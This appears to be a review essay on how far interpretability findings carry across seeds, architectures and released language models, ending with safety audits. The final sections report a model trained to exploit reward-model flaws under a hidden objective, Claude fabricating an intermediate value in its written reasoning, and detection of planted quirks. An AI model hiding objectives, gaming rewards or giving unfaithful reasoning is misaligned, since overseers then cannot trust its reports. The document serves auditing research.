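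That network still placed the numbers on circles, but it averaged the two points instead of adding their angles. On the 12-hour clock, the point halfway between 10 and 5 lies in the direction of half past seven, and the point halfway between 1 and 2 lies in the direction of half past one. Both pairs add up to 3, and both midpoints are on the same line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the network only needs to find the line closest to the midpoint. The area closest to each line looks like two opposite slices of pizza.

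The pizza algorithm has a weakness that the clock lacks. The midpoint between opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7, is the centre of the circle, where all the lines meet. The midpoint between 2 and 8 is there too, although the answers are 8 and 10. The formulas for the scores show the difference, with *w* as the angle between neighbouring numbers:

clock score = cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

pizza score = |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

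The extra factor in the pizza score approaches zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues therefore told the algorithms apart by checking whether the network's scores depended on the distance between the numbers. In the network with fixed attention, they isolated each main circle and compared its scores with both formulas. The pizza formula explained over 99 per cent of the variation and the clock formula about 75 per cent. The network got 32.8 per cent of sums right with only one circle and 91.4 per cent with three, because the circles fail on different pairs of numbers.

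Next, they varied the strength of attention between fixed weights and normal attention. Among networks of the same width, the algorithm changed clearly from pizza to clock as attention became stronger, though some networks in between may have used both. Since the task and the rest of the design stayed the same, this is good evidence that attention caused the difference. A reviewer would probably have learned more by asking Nanda and colleagues for a single change to the architecture than by asking for 20 more seeds.

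These networks learned more than the clock and pizza algorithms. Zhong and colleagues used a strict test for whether a network had placed the numbers on circles, and only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers and 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers passed. Some that failed arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left the algorithms those networks use for later work.

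### One algorithm or two

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. Suppose the answer to a sum on the 12-hour clock leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The first remainder allows 0, 3, 6 or 9, and the second allows 3, 7 or 11, so the answer must be 3.

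On this account, each neuron gives a similar clue by activating only for certain answers. A prime number of possible answers, such as 59 or 113, does not divide evenly into smaller groups, so these sets cannot be exact. Each neuron instead responds to answers that are close together on its circle, most strongly to those in the middle. Only one answer fits the combined clues from several circles.

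McCracken and colleagues proved that a random choice of frequencies is usually enough, and that the number required grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible answers. This would explain why Nanda and colleagues' networks, trained from different seeds, could use different frequencies and still succeed. The predicted growth held for clock networks, pizza networks and networks without attention. McCracken and colleagues also trained networks with one to four layers under many settings. In the networks without attention, they could replace every neuron with simple waves and keep perfect accuracy. Deeper transformers needed a second type of wave.

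In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and reject the claim that the two architectures learn different circuits. They grouped all the neurons that work on the same circle, studied each group as a single object, and compared hundreds of circuits. They found that the representations had equivalent shapes in both architectures. The two papers share several authors, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

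Whether there is one algorithm or two depends partly on what the description is for. McCracken and colleagues compare the abstract algorithm to a method of searching a network of links, which programmers can implement with different data structures. The abstract algorithm may be enough for someone who wants to know what kind of calculation the networks perform, but predicting which sums a network will be least confident about requires knowing whether its scores shrink for opposite numbers, which the abstract algorithm doesn't specify. A reviewer who asks whether a mechanism "generalises" to another architecture could therefore get a yes or a no from the same networks.

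Networks can also appear to differ because of the tools used to study them. Earlier work found that networks trained on modular multiplication used a dense mixture of all frequencies, which suggested a different algorithm from the one for addition, and a less interpretable one. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this result to using a mathematical transform suited to addition. With the transform suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies stand out, and they show that the network converts multiplication into addition.

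For example, every number from 1 to 6 is the remainder of some power of 3 after division by 7. 3² leaves 2 and 3³ leaves 6, so a network can multiply 2 by 6 by adding the exponents 2 and 3 to get 5. 3⁵ leaves 5, which is also the remainder of 12. Researchers would have seen the same dense mixture in more networks for as long as they kept using the wrong transform.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) studied a very different kind of model, a diffusion model, which is a type often used to generate pictures. The model received numbers as images. In the simplest version of the task, where each number always had the same image, the model also combined periodic features using trigonometric identities. This is stronger evidence of a general tendency than the same result in another transformer would be, although the task may have few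 other good solutions.

### The dispute over permutations

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. Another example is the set of all ways to rearrange a row of objects, combined by doing one rearrangement after another. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) used groups to test whether networks learn the same mechanism across related tasks. They proposed that networks represent each element as a matrix, a table of numbers that describes a transformation, and combine elements by multiplying their matrices. This would cover both rearrangements and modular addition, where the matrices describe the simplest case, rotation around a circle.

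Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, gave a different account of networks that learn rearrangements. They found that these networks use cosets, the equal-sized sets into which a smaller group divides a larger one. There are 24 ways to rearrange four cards, and the six that leave the fourth card in place form a smaller group. Sorting all 24 by where the fourth card ends up gives four cosets of six. Finding the coset that contains the answer rules out 18 of the 24, and other ways of dividing the rearrangements can narrow it down further.

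According to McCracken and colleagues, the two studies trained their networks under identical conditions, and the coset account refuted the claim that the matrix algorithm is universal. Lan and colleagues use this contradiction as a warning, but they describe a different outcome, in which Wu and colleagues reconciled the two accounts in a single framework in 2025.

A better description settled the dispute. Repeating either analysis on a hundred more networks would only have increased confidence in an incomplete account. More networks could still be useful now for testing how often the combined account holds.

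McCracken and colleagues propose a version of universality in which networks use exact or approximate cosets for every group. They base this conjecture on their approximate sets, which are a looser kind of coset. They did not study the groups between modular addition with a prime number, which has the least structure of any group, and rearrangements, which have the most. Researchers could refute the conjecture by showing convincingly that a single network trained on one of those groups works in some other way.

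### Language models from different seeds

Comparing seeds is harder in language models because nobody knows the correct algorithm in advance. One approach is to look for individual neurons that respond to the same text in each model. In 2024 Wes Gurnee and colleagues did this for GPT-2 models trained from different seeds and found that only a small share of neurons had counterparts across models.

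A lack of matching neurons is weak evidence that models work differently. In Nanda and colleagues' networks, a neuron tuned to frequency 14 had no exact counterpart in any of the other four networks, yet all five used the same algorithm. The mismatch does show that a paper about what one neuron does will often not apply to a separately trained model, even if a paper about the wider mechanism would.

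Trott compared attention heads instead. The study measured how strongly each head in a model attends to the previous token, in nine seeds of each of four Pythia models, with 14 million to 410 million weights. Each of the 36 models read ten English stories of about 1,000 words at 16 points during its training. For a sentence of *n* tokens, a head's score is the average share of attention that each token after the first gives to the one before it:

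score = [*A*(2, 1) + *A*(3, 2) + … + *A*(*n*, *n* − 1)] / (*n* − 1)

Here *A*(3, 2) is the share of attention that goes from the third token to the second. Trott followed the highest-scoring head in each model through training. These heads appeared at about the same time in every seed, after around 1,000 training steps (two billion tokens). A single curve based only on the training step accounted for 95 per cent of the variation across all four model sizes. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and more quickly, and their strongest heads gave more attention to the previous token.

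| Comparison | Average correlation between training curves |
|---|---|
| Different seeds, same size | 0.99 |
| Different sizes | 0.95 |

These correlations make the similarity look slightly greater than it is. Any two curves that start low, rise and then level off will be strongly correlated, even if they rise at somewhat different times. The shared starting point is better evidence, because the measure doesn't force it to be the same.

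The position of the heads was less consistent. In the smallest model, the strongest heads appeared in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Positions varied more between sizes, although attention to the previous token showed some tendency to peak in the middle layers and weaken in later ones.

A researcher who found such a head in layer 3 of one seed could therefore predict fairly safely when similar heads appear in other Pythia models, but not in which layer. The finding covers only one simple behaviour in models from the same family, trained on the same data. Trott also measured only where the heads attend and did not ablate them, so they may contribute differently to the predictions of different models.

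### One quirk, seven training methods

How a model acquired a behaviour can also affect whether researchers can detect it. This matters for safety research that uses model organisms, which are models trained to have a known trait so that researchers can test methods of finding it. Most are finished models given some extra training on the trait. Success at finding it is informative about harmful traits in real models only if those traits are about as easy to find.

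Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method matters. They trained three harmless quirks into a small open model, OLMo2-1B, each in seven ways. The quirks were believing eight false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and mentioning submarines when discussing military topics.

Six of the methods add training at the end, using example conversations, documents that embed the quirk indirectly, or pairs of answers in which one is marked as better (direct preference optimisation, or DPO). Each of these three kinds of training comes with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh method puts the quirk into the model's original DPO training by changing some of the data that OLMo's developers used. The changed data made up less than 2.5 per cent of the total, according to the team's summary of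 an earlier version with 54 models.

The current study covers 61 models, including some based on Google's Gemma 3. Szablewski and colleagues also created 96 "students", which learned a quirk by training on the answers of another model that had it. They adjusted the training so that different versions of the same quirk appeared about equally often. Otherwise, a tool might have done better on one model simply because its quirk was stronger.

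They then tried to find the quirks with four interpretability tools. One was the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activations. It had to identify the quirk while that other model processed unrelated text.

| How the model got its quirk | Average accuracy of activation oracles |
|---|---|
| All seven direct training methods | 41.1% |
| Original DPO training only | 10.8% |
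| Trained on another model's answers | 16.3% |
| Same, if the other model learned from example conversations | 28.9% |
| Same, if the other model learned from documents | 21.7% |
| Same, if the other model learned through DPO | 5.6% |

A team that tested this tool only on models trained with example conversations could have reported that it was useful for finding hidden behaviour. It would have seemed almost useless on students of models trained through DPO, even though those students expressed their quirks at a similar rate. The ranking of training methods also changed between quirks, tools and sometimes base models, so researchers cannot test only the hardest method.

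Szablewski and colleagues trained the cake models with the data in three different orders and got similar results each time. They varied the order only for that quirk, which was hard to find in most models anyway. Mixing in unrelated data, which researchers had expected to make quirks harder to find, had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it substantially reduced accuracy twice, increased it twice and made little difference in the other four.

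Reviewers have good reason to ask for more models here, because a paper about a detection tool usually claims that the tool will work on untested models. Three more training runs that differ only in data order would probably add little, but one with a different training method could overturn the result. Szablewski and colleagues advise researchers to test tools on models made in many ways and not to treat any single model's result as meaningful by itself.

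Their study also has limits. The models have only about a billion weights, and a preference for Italian food may leave different traces in a model than a tendency to deceive. The team changed only one stage of the original training, and they expect quirks from earlier stages to be even harder to find. Most of the successful detections relied on comparing the model with a version that lacked the quirk, which auditors of a real system may not have.

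Matching models on how often a quirk appears may not make them equivalent in other ways. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* warns that training in a trait can also make a model less coherent or less capable, and so less like the models people use. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes checking that an organism shows the trait reliably, keeps its general abilities, and has natural-looking outputs and internal activations on ordinary prompts. It lists Szablewski and colleagues' study among those that reported only the first check, although they did run a basic coherence check on some outputs. Some of the differences they found could therefore come from side effects of the training, which would be another reason not to rely on one organism.

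### From small networks to large ones

Controlled training can identify the cause of a difference, but the same cause may have a different effect in networks of another size. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, wider networks needed stronger attention to switch from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm, and deeper networks were less likely to use circles at all. A researcher who had studied only narrow, one-layer networks would have been wrong about both the switching point and how common the two algorithms were.

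Nanda, who led the research on modular addition, doubts that such networks are good substitutes for language models. Nanda and Lieberum (2022) published an early account of the work, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, and Nanda later added a review of it. In the review, Nanda describes the work as proof that researchers can reverse-engineer a trained network in detail, but says that people overrate the specific findings. The techniques were closely tied to modular addition, and even a one-layer language model is much harder to understand. Nanda considers small language models decent stand-ins for more advanced AI, but doesn't think the same of networks trained on arithmetic unless the task captures an important property of real models.

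Studying larger models this way quickly becomes expensive. The 25 BERT models that Sellam and colleagues trained took a great deal of computing, although BERT is tiny by current standards. Outside researchers cannot retrain a leading model with nine seeds or switch off part of its attention to see what changes. For evidence about large models, they mostly have to compare the ones developers have released, which often differ in architecture, data and training method at once.

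## Searching for the same mechanism across released language models

Comparing released models costs far less than training new ones, but researchers need a rule for recognising the same mechanism in each. A loose rule can match components that behave alike but do different jobs, while applying a strict one can take almost as much work as the original case study.

### Induction heads

The best-known mechanism that recurs across models is the induction circuit, which completed "Mr D" with "urs" in the earlier example. One head records which token came before each position. A head in a later layer, the induction head, uses that record to find the token that followed the current token the last time it appeared, and copies it.

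Researchers at Anthropic had worked out how induction heads operate in two-layer transformers with no feed-forward blocks. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues then analysed 34 of Anthropic's own unreleased transformers in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). Identifying the mechanism from the weights was too complicated in the larger models, so they defined induction heads by their behaviour. They gave each model a random sequence of tokens and then repeated it. During the repeat, an induction head had to attend to the token that had followed the current token the first time, and its output had to raise that token's score.

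In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. At the same time, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Olsson and colleagues called this in-context learning and measured it by how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Ordinary one-layer models showed neither change. When the researchers changed the architecture so that a single layer could form induction heads, in-context learning improved in one-layer models too.

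They also ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads, but none on their full-scale models. They rated their own evidence as follows:

| Claim | Small models without feed-forward blocks | Small models with them | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They produce most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

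The 34 models therefore gave good evidence that induction heads are common, but weaker evidence that they matter as much in large models as in small ones.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the importance of induction heads and function vector heads in 12 released models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families. They used the more common meaning of in-context learning, which is picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Function vector heads encode what task the examples illustrate.

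Ablating induction heads reduced accuracy, but heads that scored highly as one type also tended to score fairly highly as the other. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the top 2 per cent of function vector heads, ablating induction heads did about as little damage as ablating random heads in models with over a billion weights. Ablating function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did serious damage. In the smallest model, with 70 million weights, the two types mattered about equally.

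On Olsson and colleagues' measure, induction heads still mattered more than function vector heads in most of the larger models. Their result therefore held, but many researchers had wrongly assumed that it extended to learning from examples. Simply repeating the ablations in larger models would not have corrected that assumption, because the overlap between the two types of head made induction heads look important there too.

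### The names circuit in other models

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) investigated whether the circuit that picks the right name in GPT-2 small also serves other tasks. GPT-2 small did poorly on their second task, so they switched to GPT-2 medium and first had to find the name circuit again. All the types of attention head from the original study were active in GPT-2 medium.

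In the second task, the model reads about a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and then has to give the pencil's colour. Merullo and colleagues found that 25 of the 32 most important heads (78 per cent) were the same for both tasks. In both, some heads detect a repeated word and others copy an item from a list. The main difference is that the names circuit signals which name to ignore, while the colour circuit signals which colour to copy.

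Shared heads alone are weak evidence, since Li and Subramani found that circuits for quite different tasks can overlap heavily. Merullo and colleagues also adjusted four heads to make the colour circuit work more like the names circuit. Accuracy rose from 49.6 to 93.7 per cent, and later heads responded as expected from the names circuit. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) concludes more narrowly that reuse can happen, but that nobody should presume it will succeed or fail in a new setting.

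In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits for four tasks through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. For the names task, they assigned an attention head a role, such as name mover, only if it passed a test of that function and ablating it made the answer worse.

The algorithm stayed much the same during training, although the heads that carried it out changed. One name mover head in Pythia-160M acquired its role after 4 billion tokens and lost it at 30 billion, when other heads took over. To check that the algorithm was stable, Tigges and colleagues ablated the heads responsible for each step and compared the effect with that of ablating every head that could influence the step. The proposed heads generally accounted for more than half of the effect in models with at least 160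 million weights.

The models differed somewhat by size. Pythia-160M, for instance, did not use the duplicate token heads that larger models used. Tigges and colleagues also warn that harder tasks may allow more solutions, and they note that they studied only one family of models, all with the same architecture and training data.

Both studies changed the interpretation of the negative name movers, which work against the correct answer in GPT-2 small. In GPT-2 medium, the one active head of this type was the most important head in the circuit. It attends to the repeated name, so it lowers the score of the wrong answer. Similar heads also help in Pythia. Testing more prompts on GPT-2 small would probably not have revealed this role.

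Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, found much less agreement between three models that each use about a billion weights at a time. Xu grouped heads by where they attended, ablated each group and compared the damage with that from random heads in the same layers. Across four tasks and three models, no two of the 12 combinations had the same most important group with a similar effect. The results for the names task show the contrast:

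| Model | Most important group | Change in accuracy after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | Previous token heads | −82 points |
| OLMo 1B | S-inhibition heads | −32 points |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | Name movers | −18 points |

These models may be more alike than the table suggests. Ablating the name movers in Pythia 1B raised accuracy by 7 points, which led Xu to conclude that they were not a cause of the answer. But ablating the name movers in GPT-2 small also did little damage, because backup heads took over. When Xu ablated the name movers and S-inhibition heads together, Pythia's accuracy fell by 53 points and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. This result looks more like the original circuit and fits better with the results of Tigges and colleagues.

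Xu reports that GPT-2 small prefers the right name only 57 per cent of the time, while Wang, Variengien and colleagues report 99.3 per cent. Such a large gap suggests that the two studies tested the model differently, which is another reason for caution.

*Beyond Patching* (2026) also found only partial agreement between models. It grouped tasks by how similar their circuits were and got nearly the same groups in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. But nine heads that were candidates for a general role across tasks did no better than random heads in Pythia, perhaps partly because the measurements there were noisier.

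### Competition between facts and copying

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, studied what happens when a prompt contradicts a fact. A model given the prompt "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by" can recall "Apple" or copy "Google". They concluded that a few attention heads largely determine the outcome by promoting or suppressing the copied word. They validated this in GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B, which is more than 50 times as large.

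In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (TMLR, 2025), Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues reproduced the original study's main results in both models. In GPT-2 small, multiplying two heads' attention to the false answer by five raised the share of factual answers from 5 to 46 per cent. They then varied the model and the prompts.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B instead of the original models | Adjusting the most influential heads raised factual answers only from 15 to 22 per cent |
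| A question instead of a repeated sentence, in GPT-2 small | Factual answers rose to 50 per cent without any change to the heads |
| Other opening words instead of "Redefine", in GPT-2 small | With the two heads strengthened, factual answers ranged from 31 to 50 per cent |
| Prompts sorted by subject, in GPT-2 small | Strengthening the heads made factual answers the majority in only three categories |

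The last result exposed a flaw in the prompts. More than half were about vehicles, computers or electronics, and most of those asked which company made a product whose name contained the answer, such as "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007". This probably explains why the original study found factual information at the position of the product name. Prompts without such clues did not show the same pattern.

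Dotsinski and colleagues also found that GPT-2 small correctly completed only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts without the added false statement, although the original paper said it completed all of them. After they filtered the prompts properly, the main findings still held.

The Llama result is harder to interpret. To find influential heads, the researchers converted the model's internal activations into scores for words, a method that may be unreliable in larger models. Llama may spread the work over more heads, or the method may have missed the specialised ones.

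If a reviewer had asked Ortu and colleagues to test a second model, the results would have agreed with those from the first. Asking for different prompts on GPT-2 small would have exposed more of the problems. The computing would also have been feasible, since the final results for all three models took 57 hours on one graphics processor. The amount of work needed on the code was less predictable, as it was spread over several versions and needed substantial repairs.

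### Comparing numbers in Qwen, Llama and Gemma

Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, studied one model in detail and then looked for the same circuit in five others. All six models correctly answered at least 98 per cent of the prompts, which were questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?"

In Qwen2.5-3B, two heads in layer 24 had the largest effect on the answer. Activations for "yes" and "no" prompts were not clearly separate before that layer but were separate after it. This suggests that the two heads produce the result of the comparison rather than just pass it on. Both receive information from a head in layer 20. One mainly influences a neuron that promotes "Yes", and the other a neuron that promotes "No".

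For the other models, the main test was whether one or two influential heads appeared at the point where the answer first became readable. The three other Qwen models passed, although the heads were in different layers. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B failed because the answer was readable before the layer with the most influential head. In these two models, the head therefore seemed to strengthen an existing signal.

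Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the circuit is highly consistent within the Qwen family but does not carry over cleanly to others. However, the strongest connection they list between two heads varied widely within Qwen, scoring 0.40 in Qwen3-1.7B, 0.15 in Qwen2.5-3B, 0.06 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.02 in Qwen3-4B. They also say that no head in Llama stood out sharply, but Llama's top head scored 0.23 and the next 0.09, a wider gap than in Qwen2.5-7B, where the top two scored 0.22 and 0.13.

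The more detailed tests had to start from a few clearly important heads, so Bhardia and colleagues ran them only on the Qwen models. They acknowledge that Llama and Gemma may contain a circuit spread over many components. Both models are also larger than any of the four Qwen models, so size, rather than model family, could explain the difference.

### One refusal direction or several

Researchers can cover more models if they make a simpler claim. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) reported that in each of 13 chat models, a single direction (one pattern across the model's activations) largely controls whether the model refuses a request. This finding identifies something that affects refusal but doesn't explain how a model recognises which requests to refuse.

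Later work has complicated the result. *Minionese* (2026) summarises two studies from 2025. One found that many different directions can control refusal, and the other found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals, including refusals for safety reasons and refusals of unclear requests. The directions differed between sets but had a common core. These revisions came from separating things that the original study had treated as one, rather than from finding a model beyond the original 13 that behaved differently.

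### Models without attention

Researchers have developed most interpretability methods on transformers, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats whether these methods transfer to other architectures as an open question. One alternative is the state-space model, of which Mamba is the best known. A transformer can access each earlier token, but a state-space model processes the text in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size.

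In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared Pythia-160M with a Mamba model of similar size. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into many simpler features. For each Pythia feature, they looked for the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most strongly with its own across a million tokens of text. They repeated the comparison within Pythia to see how high a correlation they could expect.

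| Pythia-160M compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Mamba-130M | 0.74 |
| Pythia-160M trained from another seed | 0.76 |
| The same Pythia model, with newly trained autoencoders | 0.81 |

Changing the architecture therefore lowered the score only slightly more than changing the seed did. Without the within-Pythia comparisons, 0.74 would have been hard to interpret. But the two models shared a training dataset and tokenizer, which probably increased the similarity. The closest matches were also mostly simple features, such as those that respond to one word or punctuation mark.

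Models can have similar features even when their activations differ overall. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) found that Mamba models spread the variation in their activations more evenly and over more dimensions than comparable transformers.

Wang, Ge and colleagues also found that Mamba has a counterpart to the induction circuit. The difference is that Mamba often stores information about a token at the next position, using a short convolution that mixes each token with the few before it.

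Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, studied the same ability in small models they trained themselves. Given "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", a model had to answer "3". The researchers corrupted the first "C" and then restored the correct activations at one position before the second layer. If the model uses ordinary induction, restoring them at "3" should bring back the answer, because the model has stored the link to "C" there.

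This returned the probability of the right answer to 100 per cent in the transformer, but in the largest Mamba model it reached only 5 per cent. Restoring the activations at the final "C" brought Mamba back to its normal 90 per cent, so its first layer had already linked "C" to "3" and retrieved the answer. Further tests showed that Mamba also relies on an induction-like step, but carries it out with the short convolution. How similar the two mechanisms are depends on whether the description includes the components that perform each step.

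Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, found more similarity among released models. They studied how Llama-3.1-8B and two state-space models, Falcon-Mamba-7B and Llamba-8B, answer multiple-choice questions. In each model, a "gather" head collects the content of each option at that option's last token. An "aggregate" head in a later layer then uses these summaries to select the answer's letter.

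They tested this by cutting each model down and restricting the key heads to the proposed behaviour. Accuracy stayed the same in all three. In the cut-down Llama, removing either of the two key heads reduced accuracy from 66 per cent to about 25 per cent, no better than guessing. The state-space models performed the same steps less precisely and needed more heads. With one aggregate head, the cut-down Llama reached 98 per cent of its score, while Falcon-Mamba needed four to reach 86 per cent.

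Llamba adds little independent evidence. Its developers trained it to imitate Llama, and its gather and aggregate heads are in the same two layers as Llama's. Falcon-Mamba is therefore the better test of whether the mechanism arises in a model that wasn't trained to imitate a transformer.

Bick and colleagues attribute the conflict between their results and those of Arora and colleagues to differences in models and tasks. Arora and colleagues used networks with at most three layers on artificial problems, while Bick and colleagues used large models trained on ordinary text.

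### Breadth, depth and what the searches look for

Automated tools have made broad comparisons much faster. *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes software that searched for circuits in models from six families on the names and greater-than tasks, with each run taking about one and a half to six minutes. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) studies open models using attribution graphs, the kind of map that Anthropic's circuit tracing produced for Claude. It reports that circuits for modular arithmetic were 52 to 82 per cent similar in structure across GPT-2, Pythia and Llama.

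Such figures are hard to interpret without knowing what the shared parts do. Given Makou and colleagues' findings, we also need to know how similar the results would be if the same model were searched twice.

The studies that covered more models generally explained less of the mechanism in each.

| Study | Models | What it established |
|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | 34 | Induction heads are common; their importance in large models rests on correlation |
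| Arditi and colleagues | 13 | One direction largely controls refusal, but not how the model decides to refuse |
| Yin and Steinhardt | 12 | Which type of head matters for learning from examples |
| Bhardia and colleagues | 6 | The main parts of a circuit in four models, and its apparent absence in two |
| Bick and colleagues | 3 in the main test | Two steps of a mechanism, with a direct test of each |
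| Merullo and colleagues | 1 | Most of a circuit, its use in a second task, and a successful intervention |

Some studies are also narrower than their model counts suggest, because related models add less evidence than unrelated ones. All the Pythia models share a dataset, Xu's OLMo and OLMoE models share another, and the Qwen models come from one developer.

Most of the broad studies relied on an earlier in-depth one. Olsson and colleagues knew what to look for because of the work on two-layer transformers. Tigges and colleagues, Merullo and colleagues, and Xu used the types of attention head first described in GPT-2 small. Bick and colleagues built on a study of multiple-choice answers in a single model, Chinchilla-70B. Matching features between Pythia and Mamba did not require a known circuit, but it showed only which features were active on the same text, not what they did.

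A search based on an earlier case study can show that a new model has the same heads as the old one, but if the new model works differently, the search may show only that those heads are missing. For this reason, Bhardia and colleagues could not trace the circuits in Llama and Gemma, the two models where they could have learned the most from another detailed case study.

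## Safety audits of one deployed model

A company deciding whether to release an AI model needs to know how that particular model behaves. If auditors find a mechanism that leads it to deceive users, the finding matters even if no other model has the mechanism, so there is no point in making them look for it in Llama first. The auditors' tools, however, do need to be tried on other models, because auditors do not know in advance what is wrong with a new model and so cannot use it to learn how often a tool misses problems.

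### How Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of Texas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined many kinds of behaviour, including arithmetic, poetry and refusals, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. The self-published study includes interactive diagrams.

Their main tool was the attribution graph, a map of the steps that lead from one prompt to one answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method, which has five main steps:

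1. Train a "replacement model" that imitates the original's feed-forward blocks but consists of features, which are easier to interpret than neurons. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.
2. Run one prompt. Keep the original model's attention patterns, and add an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce its activations.
3. Calculate how strongly each active feature influences later features and the answer, and remove the parts of the graph that contribute little.
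4. Work out what the remaining features represent from the texts that activate them, and group those with similar meanings.
5. Suppress or activate these groups in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step is essential because the graph describes the replacement model, which may not work the way Claude does.

One of the prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completes with "Austin". The model could have worked this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas to Austin, or memorised a similar sentence. The graph showed both. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "Austin", but a direct path also ran from "Dallas" to "Austin".

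When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features found using a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not produce the capital of California.

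Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these capture only a small part of what the model does. The method also takes attention patterns as given, so it cannot explain why a head attends where it does. Explaining this was a large part of the account of the names circuit in GPT-2 small.

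Some intervention results are weaker evidence than they seem. The technique holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so some effects before that layer are certain to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's output.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" presents its case studies as existence proofs, with no guarantee that the same mechanisms operate elsewhere. An existence proof can be enough for an audit. In one example, Claude worked backward from a target answer and made up an intermediate value in its written reasoning to reach it. This one case shows that auditors cannot always trust the model's written reasoning. Showing that a model never does something is much harder, especially with a method that fails on most prompts.

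### A model with a planted objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested whether auditors could find a problem that the researchers had deliberately introduced into a language model. The researchers trained the model to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One of these supposed flaws was a preference for recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate did not belong. The model also learned to exploit flaws that it had never been rewarded for exploiting in training.

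Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found the objective, using techniques that included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and analysis of the training data. The fourth could only prompt the model and read its answers, and did not find it.

The result suggests that access matters, but the unsuccessful team lacked both the weights and the training data, so it is unclear which would have helped more. Because all four teams studied the same model, the exercise compared several auditors but tested only once whether hidden objectives are easy to find. Szablewski and colleagues' work on planted quirks showed how much that can depend on the training method.

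Lindsey and colleagues drew attribution graphs of this model too. They were surprised to find that features representing reward model flaws were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, even when the flaws were irrelevant. But these features explained only part of the model's behaviour. When asked for the best ingredient for a soup, the model answered "Chocolate", mainly because of a separate tendency to add chocolate to any recipe. The path through the reward model features was weak, although suppressing them changed the answer to "vegetables".

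This matters for fixing the model as well as diagnosing it, because a developer who saw only the strange recipes might train the habit away and leave the objective in place.

### What an audit that finds nothing is worth

Lindsey and colleagues warn against relying on their method to certify that a model is safe. If it found no problem, they write, "there would be a significant chance we just missed the problem". How much reassurance an audit provides depends on its detection rate, the share of dangerous models in which it would find the danger. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous before the audit, *d* is the detection rate, and the audit never raises a false alarm, then:

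probability of danger after finding nothing = *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

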